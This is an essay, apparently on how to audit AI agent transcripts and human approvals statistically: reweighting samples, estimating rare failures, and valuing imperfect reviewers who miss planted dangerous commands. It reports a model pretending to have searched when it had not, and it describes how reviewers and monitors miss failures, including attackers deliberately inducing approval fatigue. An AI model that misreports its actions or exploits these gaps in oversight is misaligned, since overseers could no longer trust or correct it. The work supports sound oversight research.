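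Targeted audits alone can't provide that estimate. Suppose a tax office receives 10,000 returns and its software flags 500 as suspicious. Auditors check every second flagged return, 250 in all, and find that 100 are wrong. They also check one in a hundred of the rest, 95 in all, and find four wrong. Among the returns they checked, the error rate is 40% for flagged returns and 30% overall. Both figures are far above the error rate for the whole population.

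To get that rate, the office has to weight each error by one over its chance of selection. Each error among the flagged returns stands for two returns, and each error among the others stands for a hundred:

(100 × 2 + 4 × 100) / 10,000 = 6%

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It also shows that about 400 of the 600 wrong returns were never flagged, which the office couldn't have learned from the flagged returns alone.

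The correction works only if every return has a nonzero chance of selection and the auditors know that chance. An auditor who picks whatever looks odd doesn't know it, and so has no probability to divide by. Even when the chances are known, large weights make the estimate unstable. One more error among the 95 unflagged returns would have raised the estimate from 6% to 7%.

The same correction works for AI transcripts, and an automated judge can make it more precise. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) starts with a model's prediction m of whether each transcript contains a failure. If a person also reviews the transcript and gives the verdict y, the method adds a correction:

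m + (y − m)/φ

Here φ is the chance that the transcript would go to a person. Averaging this over all transcripts gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, even if the model's predictions are badly wrong, as long as the auditor sets these chances before the review begins. Better predictions make the corrections smaller and the estimate steadier. In a simulation in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), adaptively choosing cases for human audit and then reweighting them cost about 10% less than auditing at a fixed rate, with the same accuracy.

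### What random transcripts can show

OpenAI has tested random sampling. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the same graders checked its real conversations to see how accurate the predictions had been. The study covered four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 and about 1.3 million conversations.

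The team compared this with OpenAI's usual test on "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the random sample predicted the direction 92% of the time. The challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. They are a targeted sample with unknown selection probabilities, and a new model may handle them better than earlier models did yet misbehave more often in ordinary conversations.

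The random sample predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. The results also depend on automated graders, since people could not have read 1.3 million conversations.

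With human reviewers, the size of the sample soon becomes the main limitation. If a failure occurs in a share p of transcripts, the chance that n random reviews include at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Reviewing 600 transcripts gives a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 200 transcripts, but only a 0.6% chance of catching one that occurs once in 100,000. Raising that second chance to 95% would take about 300,000 reviews, or 6,000 working days for one person reviewing fifty a day.

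How reassuring 600 clean transcripts are therefore depends on the type of failure. They are good evidence that the true rate is below about 0.5%. That would be an excellent result for clumsy wording but almost useless for deleting customers' data, because a system with a million conversations a day could still delete data up to 5,000 times a day. OpenAI's much larger sample has the same problem with rarer failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

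### Transcripts picked by an automated judge

An automated judge can read every transcript and pass the suspicious ones to a person. This makes better use of the person's time if the judge flags most of the real failures, but the person can't check that by reading only the flagged transcripts.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compares human review with an automatic quality gate for an agent that takes food and drink orders. People read whole batches of test conversations and listed the problems. In one batch, they found nine recurring problems, two of which the gate had caught. In another batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 separate defects, but the gate had passed every conversation, so auditors who read only failed conversations would have found none of those defects.

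A common way to estimate the true failure rate is to divide the share of conversations the judge flags by the share of real failures it catches. If a judge catches 22% of failures, raises no false alarms and flags 1% of conversations, the true failure rate is about 4.5%. But if the judge flags nothing, the estimate is zero, however many failures there are.

The gate did badly mostly because the company had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed checks, not to the AI judge's assessments. The judge had noted a possible bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described problems with the customer's cart or with confirming an order. An auditor who chose conversations by these notes would have found many more problems. This is one company's product, so the numbers are weak evidence about AI judges in general. But such a mistake is easy to make and hard to notice without reading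 some unflagged conversations.

### Deciding whether an update is an improvement

An AI judge's confidence can also mislead an audit that compares two versions of a model. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) considers a developer who wants to know whether an update made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither, within some tolerance. An AI judge predicts which version answered each question correctly, and people label a few questions, one at a time. As in an election audit, labelling stops when a running score of the evidence is high enough. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most 5%.

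Neyman's rule concentrates on questions where the judge is unsure, because they add most to the variance of the estimated change. Suppose the judge is 99% confident that only the new version got a certain question right. The rule would seldom select this question, so its label would get a large weight, like an unflagged tax return. If the judge turned out to be wrong, the estimate would drop sharply. To keep its guarantee, the test has to allow for such a drop with every label it collects, so it has to raise the score cautiously even if the judge is never wrong.

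Zhou and colleagues instead calculate the chance of selecting each question that lets the audit reach a verdict soonest. Every question gets a minimum chance, proportional to how far its true result could fall below the judge's prediction. They tested this on four updates of open models, using the known answers to a large set of multiple-choice questions in place of human labels. The table compares the average number of labels other rules needed with the number theirs needed.

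| How the rule chose questions | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| For the fastest verdict | 1 |
| At random, with the judge's predictions | 1.36 |
| Half Neyman, half random | 1.82 |
| At random, without the judge | 5.41 |
| Neyman | 9.47 |

Neyman's rule was worse than ignoring the judge. In simulations, it needed more labels as the judge became more accurate. In the hardest case, it went from needing 1,426 labels with a judge that was right 93.3% of the time to 2,743 with one that was right 99.9% of the time, because a more confident judge left more questions almost unchecked.

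This is unusually direct evidence that the best sample for an estimate can be a poor one for a verdict. But the factor of 9.47 overstates the practical benefit, because it depends on a strict guarantee that holds whenever labelling stops, and mixing in some random questions removes most of the problem. Compared with random questions and a good judge, the new rule needed about a quarter fewer labels.

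### Searching for rare, severe failures

Auditors have to search for failures that are too rare to appear in a random sample. How they should search again depends on what they want to know. One confirmed transcript is enough to show that a model *can* help someone make a poison, however they found it. But to estimate how often the model would do so, they need to correct for how the search selected cases.

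In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 1.6% of them when it gave its single most likely answer, but when the team collected 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74%. A test with one answer per request would miss nearly all of this risk.

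Collecting 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of computing, so the team made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity while it wrote. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in 50. Each such answer then counts as 1/200 of a failure. About ten of 500 samples from the unsafe version should be harmful, and together they count as 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the original would have only a 5% chance of containing even one harmful answer.

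The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside auditors often lack, and the unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. It also gives a rate for each request, so auditors need to know how often people make such requests to estimate the rate in real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which searches for prompts that make a model consume excessive resources, finds that its estimates vary substantially with the assumed mix of prompts.

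*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from a small test. It estimates the probability that each query leads to a bad answer, even if it has not done so yet, then uses the ten highest probabilities to project how high the worst one would be among many more queries. With 900 queries, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk for 90,000 queries. Forecasts this imprecise may still be enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable. If a developer would accept a risk of one in a thousand and the forecast is one in a million, a tenfold error would not change the decision.

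A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the failures may lie where the method doesn't look. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating realistic transcripts that show a chosen rare behaviour, and it measures how much of the behaviour's natural range each method covers. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour appears and then trains a copy of the model on those examples. The baseline is hard to use for the rarest failures, because it relies on chance to find the first examples.

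## What a review is worth when the reviewer can miss things

The calculations for the payment-system updates assumed a reviewer who is always right. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches a share s of harmful updates and never raises a false alarm. An objection then proves that the update is harmful, so the company should block it. But an update that the reviewer clears could still be a harmful one that the reviewer missed.

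Without a review, the company should block update B, which has a 2% chance of causing a $10,000 breakdown, and accept an expected loss of $98 from needless delay. If the company follows the reviewer's verdict, the only remaining loss comes from missed breakdowns:

0.02 × (1 − s) × $10,000 = $200(1 − s)

The company can also ignore the clearance and keep blocking, for $98. The value of the review, in dollars, is what it saves when the company picks the better of the two:

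value = 98 − min(98, 200(1 − s)) = max(0, 200s − 102)

The review is worth nothing until s passes 0.51. After that, each extra percentage point adds $2.

| Share of harmful updates caught | Chance of harm after a clearance | Best action after a clearance | Value if the default is to block | Value if the default is to allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5% | Block | $0 | $50 |
| 50% | 1.0% | Block | $0 | $100 |
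| 75% | 0.5% | Allow | $48 | $150 |
| 90% | 0.2% | Allow | $78 | $180 |
| 100% | 0% | Allow | $98 | $200 |

When a reviewer who catches a quarter of harmful updates clears an update, the chance that it is harmful falls from 2% to 1.5%. That is still above the decision threshold of about 1%, so blocking the update is still the better choice. A company that treated clearance as permission would raise its expected loss from $98 to $150. Many approval prompts do treat it as permission, since the command runs as soon as someone clicks "approve". The theorem that free information never hurts doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the company makes the best use of the reviewer's answer.

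The last column shows the value of review if the company would otherwise let every update run, at an expected loss of $200. Review then appears to be worth $200 × s, so it seems to help at any catch rate above zero. But switching the default to blocking saves $200 − $98 = $102 without any review. If reviewers catch half of the harmful updates, review saves only $100, and the company would do slightly better to block every update and give the reviewers other work.

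The reviewer's catch rate also affects which cases are worth sending for review. If the company would otherwise block an update to the payment system, a reviewer with a 90% catch rate can help only if the chance of harm is below about 9%. With a 25% catch rate, the chance of harm must be below 1.3%. Update C has a 40% chance of harm, so reviewing it helps only if the catch rate is above 98.5%. At a 90% catch rate, reviewing B is worth $78 and reviewing C is worth nothing. Reviewing the spreadsheet is worth 40 cents, so even that is a better use of time than reviewing C.

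Weak reviewers are more useful for updates that the company would rightly allow without review. If an update has a 0.5% chance of harm, allowing it has an expected loss of $50. A reviewer who catches a harmful update with probability s saves $50 × s, however small s is, because one objection is enough to change the decision.

### Why a little information can be worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described this kind of flat stretch in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984). They showed that, under fairly general conditions, the first small amount of information has no value at the margin. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* concludes that useful information must have increasing returns over some range, since free information never has a negative value. For update B, raising the catch rate from 0 to 51% gains nothing, and raising it from 51% to 100% gains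 $98.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains that when the number of actions is limited, each is best over a range of beliefs. If the current belief is well inside one of these ranges, an answer that barely moves it can't change the action.

Increasing returns are a reason to concentrate effort. Suppose two reviewers each catch half of the harmful updates, and their misses are independent. Their reviews are worth nothing if they check one update each, but when both check the same update, they catch a harmful one 75% of the time, and the pair of reviews is worth $48.

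Whitmeyer mainly argues that the flat stretch depends on how one measures the amount of information, as Radner and Stiglitz had acknowledged. If we compare only the most useful source of each size, even a very small amount has value. For update B, a reviewer might be able to prove that some harmless updates are harmless, perhaps by running them on a copy of the system, but say nothing about the rest. If this works for a share t of harmless updates, the review is worth $98t, or $9.80 when the share is one in ten. A review that catches half of the harmful updates is worth nothing. It therefore makes sense to ask reviewers for evidence of safety when the default is to block, and for evidence of harm when the default is to allow.

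### How often people catch a dangerous command

We can't infer s from the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. If exactly 3% of commands were harmful, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. To measure s, someone has to plant commands known to be harmful.

Anthropic did this in a study it published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved the command.

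The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's block rate did not change with session length.

For update B, a review with a 13.6% catch rate would be worth nothing if the default were to block and $27 if the default were to allow. With an 89% catch rate, it would be worth $76 even if the default were to block.

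Real developers may do better than the testers, who had no files of their own to lose, but people may also take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated. The fall from 17% to 5% is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the planted command at random. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The published results also omit how many safe commands the testers and the check refused, so they cover only one of the two kinds of error.

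Anthropic was also testing its own product. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. But he wrote in a blog post that the check still misses 11% of the commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these flaws probably don't explain all of it.

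Some users turn off all permission checks, and 43% of people who use Claude Code from the command line have written a rule that lets the agent run programs in a language such as Python without asking. In practice, such a rule lets the agent do almost anything.

Users read some of what Claude Code shows them, since they reject 39% of its plans. Plans may need more correction than single commands, but they also arrive less often and affect more of the work, which would give people a reason to pay attention. However, approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

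### People miss rare targets more often

Dangerous commands are probably rare in ordinary work, and rarity makes people more likely to miss things. The best-known evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

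Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found much the same in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, where about 1% of mammograms then showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work were found by all six.

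Besides the rarity of cancer, the two settings differed in that the six radiologists knew the later session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that people should, if anything, try harder when they think the patients are real. A cleaner test would be very difficult, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

The effect may be stronger for even rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports Stephen Mitroff's results from a game in which players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

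*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that no target was present, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. This leads to more misses and usually fewer false alarms, which is worse overall for update B, where a missed breakdown is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay. The average shift may be an overestimate, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a possible sign that weaker results went unpublished. The shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Reviewers of AI agents seldom find out so quickly, so the effect on them may be smaller.

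*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed more of the rare targets, but in most of the analyses, rarity added little once the researchers accounted for mind wandering. The researchers still think rarity probably has some direct effect.

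Reviewers' misses complicate the choice between the two ranking criteria. Ranking by value of information favours cases like B, where 98 of every 100 updates are harmless and a reviewer may stop looking carefully. Ranking by entropy favours cases with about a 50% chance of harm, which should keep the reviewer more alert. Suppose a reviewer matches the radiologists' rates, catching 70% of harmful updates like B and 88% of those like C. Reviewing B is then worth $38, less than half its value with a perfect reviewer. Reviewing C is still worth nothing, because it has value only if the reviewer catches more than 98.5% of harmful updates. The ranking by value therefore stays the same in this example.

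It is hard to get people to notice rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that have failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the display they haven't looked at. In the paper's experiments, planting extra targets and telling people afterwards whether they had found them did help them find the real ones. Airport security already plants images of weapons in X-rays of luggage, mainly to train and monitor staff. How much the planted targets helped in the experiments depended on how closely they resembled the real ones, so planting commands that delete files might do little to help reviewers notice a command that leaks data.

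Stakes can also affect how well people search. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned larger rewards than others, although rarity affected their performance more than reward did.

### Paying people to keep looking

A reviewer may also stop checking because it isn't worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed in 2025 that careful oversight becomes more expensive to motivate as an AI system becomes more reliable, and called this the human-AI contracting paradox.

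Suppose a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at $1 and catches 90% of the AI's errors. The company pays a bonus R whenever the final answer is right. If the AI makes errors at a rate ε, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 0.9ε, so the reviewer will check only if:

0.9εR ≥ 1

The bonus has to be about $11 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $111 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and $1,111 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Because the AI is usually right, the company pays this bonus on almost every case.

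*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves more generally that under any scheme that pays only for accuracy, the required payment grows without limit as errors become rarer, although a well-designed scheme might slow the growth. The proof assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort and that the company can't fine them. But many reviewers have other reasons to be careful, such as professional pride or fear of causing an accident.

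Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a company could rationally delay adopting a better AI, do without oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it would keep people engaged. Oversight costs less when the AI is predictably weak at certain tasks, since reviewers then know where to look.

Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors. In the example, the company could make the AI's answer wrong in 5% of cases and pay a bonus only when the reviewer corrects one of these errors. A bonus of about $22 is enough to make checking worthwhile, since 0.05 × 0.9 × $22.22 = $1. The average payment is $1 per case however reliable the AI becomes. Reviewers must not be able to tell which errors are planted, and checking the one case in twenty with a planted error takes up their time without directly protecting anything. The planted errors also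 give the company a running estimate of s.

A review's value also depends on what the reviewer sees alongside the case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. A reviewer who first sees that the AI is 98% sure an update is safe may check it less carefully, which would lower s when the AI is confidently wrong.

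### What a person knows that the AI does not

A high catch rate isn't enough if an automated check has already caught the same errors. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, measure what one source adds to another. For a person reviewing an AI's work, the measure is:

lowest expected loss using the AI's prediction alone − lowest expected loss using the AI's prediction and the person's decision

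This is the value of information again, except that the starting point already includes what the AI knows. It assumes someone combines the AI's information and the person's in the best possible way, so it gives an upper limit on what the person can add.

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, about 5%. For a rough calculation, suppose update B first goes through a check that, like auto mode, catches 89% of harmful updates. If the company then allows whatever the check clears, its expected loss is $22. A reviewer who catches 5% of the remaining harmful updates reduces that loss by only about $1, while one who catches 90% reduces it by about $20. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they give little reason to think the testers were noticing the dangers that auto mode missed.

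People often know things that the AI doesn't, but the measure uses their decisions, so knowledge a reviewer doesn't use adds nothing. The testers presumably knew they hadn't asked for the planted command, but most of them approved it anyway.

Guo and colleagues tested the measure in the opposite direction, on what an AI adds to people's judgement. In an online experiment, 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one also used two house features that people couldn't easily interpret. That model reduced people's average error by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for the other. The difference is modest, but in the direction the measure predicted. The experiment doesn't show whether the measure can also identify the cases where a human reviewer would add most to an AI's decision.

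### Sending fewer cases

So far, s has stayed the same however many cases the reviewer sees. If attention runs down, each extra case also makes the others less valuable. Suppose that all the day's updates are like B, the default is to block, and a reviewer who checks n of them catches a share 0.95 − 0.005n of the harmful ones. The numbers are invented, but they keep the arithmetic simple. Each review is worth 200s − 102 = 88 − n dollars, so the day's reviews are worth:

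n(88 − n)

Together, 10 reviews are worth $780, 44 are worth $1,936, and 88 are worth nothing. The forty-fifth review is worth $43 on its own, but it lowers the value of each of the other 44 by $1, leaving the company $1 worse off. If the company had considered each update separately, it would still have sent the forty-fifth for review.

Turan finds the same hump-shaped curve in a model of coding agents, with safety highest when the guard sends the reviewer only some of the actions. This result also comes from an assumed pattern of fatigue, not from a study of real reviewers.

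Companies have begun to argue for sending fewer actions to human reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to people. Both Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a central weakness. The Consensus also describes Google DeepMind's warning that attackers could cause this fatigue on purpose. A system that lets an agent generate unlimited requests therefore gives an attacker a way to lower s.

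A shorter queue of more consequential cases could raise s because the reviewer is less tired, harmful cases may be more common in the queue, and each decision matters more. But it could lower s in the long run. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people lose skills when automation does most of their work, which leaves them least prepared to step in when it fails. A reviewer who sees three cases a week may give each one full attention and still not know the system well enough to judge it.

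Anthropic's experiment can't show which effect is larger, because every tester faced the ordinary stream of prompts. To find out, researchers could randomly assign reviewers to long or short queues, plant the same dangerous commands in both, and run the test long enough for any loss of skill to appear.

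## Objections to ranking cases by value of information

The case for ranking reviews by value of information rests on five premises:

1. The company knows how bad each possible mistake would be.
2. Its probabilities are about right.
3. It knows which decisions each answer will serve.
4. It can compute what an answer, or a set of answers, is worth.
5. The AI system doesn't change its behaviour in response to the way people select cases.

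If all five premises hold, reviewing the most valuable set of cases reduces expected loss as much as the reviewers' time allows, more or less by definition. In practice, each premise is false to some degree, so the dispute is about how badly each can fail before another rule does better.

### Disagreement about losses

An engineer may estimate the cost of a broken payment system at $2,000 for an afternoon of repairs, while a lawyer may estimate it at $50,000 because customers could sue.

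This disagreement changes the order of two reviews only if the estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Suppose updates B and C have a 2% and a 40% chance of breaking the system, and a needless delay still costs $100. Without a review, the company should block C on either estimate, so reviewing C is worth $60, a 60% chance of saving $100. On the lawyer's estimate, the company should block B too, and reviewing it is worth $98. On the engineer's estimate of $2,000, the company should allow B, and reviewing it is worth $40, which is 2% of $2,000. The order switches when a breakdown costs $3,000, so the engineer and the lawyer only have to settle whether the cost is above or below that. People who put the cost at $5,000 and $50,000 can agree to review B first.

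The objection is stronger for routine actions that the company rightly allows. Their review value is pL, so a tenfold disagreement about the loss is also a tenfold disagreement about the value. The company could rank the cases once with the lowest plausible losses and once with the highest, then start with the cases near the top of both lists. Sturt (2026), in *The Value of Human Expertise*, suggests something similar for people who can't turn a "vibe" into a number. Each policy has a curve showing its guaranteed performance for every possible value of an unknown bound, and the decision-maker judges which values are plausible. Sturt's bound is on how good the best possible result could be, but a company could draw the same kind of curve for losses.

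Another reply is to estimate losses using coarse severity classes. Suppose one class covers losses from $1,000 to $10,000, and the company uses the geometric mean, about $3,200, for all of them. That figure is off by at most a factor of about 3.2. If every class spans a factor of ten, two routine actions can be ranked in the wrong order only if their true review values are within a factor of ten of each other. Losses can range from a few cents to millions of dollars, so even these classes would preserve much of the ranking.

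*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a rougher version, in which automated policy handles low-risk, reversible actions and people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. There is little evidence that people agree on such classes. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) reports 92.7% agreement between reviewed risk classes and a fixed rule on 300 runs of coding agents. But the expert who checked the labels started from suggested ones and accepted 295 of the 300 unchanged, so the figure is weak evidence of what an independent reviewer would have chosen. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which scores how much authority an agent has, concludes that labels such as "Moderate" and "High" need calibration, ideally with human security reviewers. Seven of its 13 agents fell in the high-risk group, and a class that large gives reviewers little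 help in deciding which cases to open first.

Any choice of rule implies some losses, so declining to state them doesn't avoid the problem. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges that look for claims a source text doesn't support. Two had nearly the same balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on good and bad responses. Perplexity's judge missed 31.5% of the bad responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the good ones, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. About 35% of the responses were bad, so GPT-6 Sol is the better choice if a miss is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a false alarm. A company that picks either judge has implicitly taken a position on that ratio.

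### Confident errors

Wrong probabilities are a more serious problem. Suppose again that a breakdown costs $10,000 and a needless delay costs $100. The model estimates a 0.01% chance of harm for a class of actions, such as edits to a certain settings file, so reviewing one seems to be worth 0.0001 × $10,000 = $1. If the true chance is 1%, a review is worth $99, close to the maximum possible with these losses. But the class stays at the bottom of the list, so nobody collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. The company allows every one of these actions and loses an average of $100 on each.

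Ranking by entropy doesn't help, since it gives the class a score of only about 0.0015 bits. Rankings by entropy and by value of information both rely on the model's own probabilities, so they overlook cases where the model is confidently wrong.

Recent language models often make confident errors. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents judge whether other agents built on the same model had solved 100 programming tasks. After seeing the finished work, agents using GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but the actual success rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% when the actual rate was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% when it was 27%. In these reviews, 72% of failed attempts were given at least a 70% chance of success. A company that sent people only the work scored below 70% would therefore have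 accepted most of the failures without human review. Telling the reviewing agents to look for bugs reduced the share of failures scored at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%.

Some overconfidence is easy to correct. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%. It tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to resolve, so someone could scale down all its estimates and still use them to rank the conjectures. But rescaling can't help when estimates barely separate good work from bad. In the programming study, it made GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates almost perfectly calibrated, yet given one success and one failure, the model would still rate the success higher only 58% of the time.

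A confidence ranking can also be useful and still miss most errors. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol had at least 90% confidence in 88% of its judgements, and those judgements contained 69% of its errors. Having people review the other 12% would catch the remaining 31% of errors, about two and a half times as many as reviewing a random 12%.

The best current models can do much better on some tasks. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a text. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The Claude models also tended to understate their confidence. This is good evidence that the present rate of confident errors can be reduced, although recognising an author is different from recognising a dangerous command. Even a 0.3% rate of harm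 would be 30 times the 0.01% in the settings-file example.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that confident errors persist because training and tests reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates of success, but that the decisions were poor because the estimates were too optimistic. Similarly, a company that correctly calculated the value of reviews from bad probabilities would make poor decisions about which cases to review.

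### Finding errors the model doesn't suspect

Asking the same model again is a weak check on its answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong. Some errors came back every time, and these didn't become rarer in larger models, although other errors did. The entropy of the sampled answers was about as good as chance, or worse, at distinguishing the repeated errors from correct answers. A second model was more useful, as a larger Llama model kept making the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model did. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may overlap more or less.

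Researchers call confident mistakes *unknown unknowns*, and were looking for ways to find them well before today's language models. In 2015, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost had people search for them unaided. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues had an algorithm do the search and asked people only for labels. In one test, they trained an image classifier on black dogs and on cats of other colours. The classifier learned to tell them apart by colour, so it confidently labelled a white dog as a cat.

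Their method groups the cases where the model is confident, putting together those with similar features and confidence. A person labels one case from each group. The algorithm then favours groups where people have found errors and gives a bonus to groups they have rarely checked. In the image test it soon concentrated on white dogs and brown dogs and seldom chose white cats. It did better than random selection, selection by lowest confidence and two methods that look for unusual cases.

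This works only if errors cluster and the recorded features can describe the clusters. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (2020) deals with mistakes caused by a missing feature. More labels of the same kind don't help with these mistakes. For example, if an agent's logs don't record whether a database has a backup, no grouping of the logs will separate the harmless deletions from the disastrous ones.

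Another reply, from within decision theory, is to treat the 0.01% as uncertain. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the true rate for the class is 1%. The average probability of harm is then 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.11%, and a review is worth about $11 instead of $1. That justifies a $10 review even without counting what the answer would reveal about the rest of the class. But it is hard to know which classes warrant such doubt, and giving every class a 10% chance of being badly misjudged would make the review queue very long.

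Parsons and Bao (2018), in *The Value of Information in Retrospect*, provide a way to check the estimates afterwards. They divide the value that some data turned out to have by its expected value. If the model is right, this ratio should average 1. For the settings file, a review that finds a harmful edit saves $10,000 when the company expected $1, so the ratio is 10,000. Under the company's estimate, that should happen once in 10,000 reviews, with only a 1% chance of it happening in the first hundred. If it does happen that early, the estimate is probably wrong. But the check requires reviews of that class, and the company would never do any if it ranked cases purely by value.

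### Answers that serve later decisions

A label collected for one decision is often reused for others. A company may train its next model on people's approvals, or add a filter with a different threshold. "Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning" gives a similar warning about using a reward model in a new environment.

A calculation that counts only the current use would undervalue a reusable label or an answer to a recurring question, such as the one about spreadsheet columns. It would also leave out benefits that are too small to notice in one case but may add up over thousands, such as learning which reviewers are reliable.

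The natural reply is to include the later uses, at least as a rough guess. If nobody knows what they will be, a company might give some weight to every possible threshold. Frankel and Kamenica's result implies that this leads back to a general measure of uncertainty such as entropy. So if the later decisions are unknown enough, ranking by value of information becomes ranking by total uncertainty, at least for the predictions that someone will eventually need.

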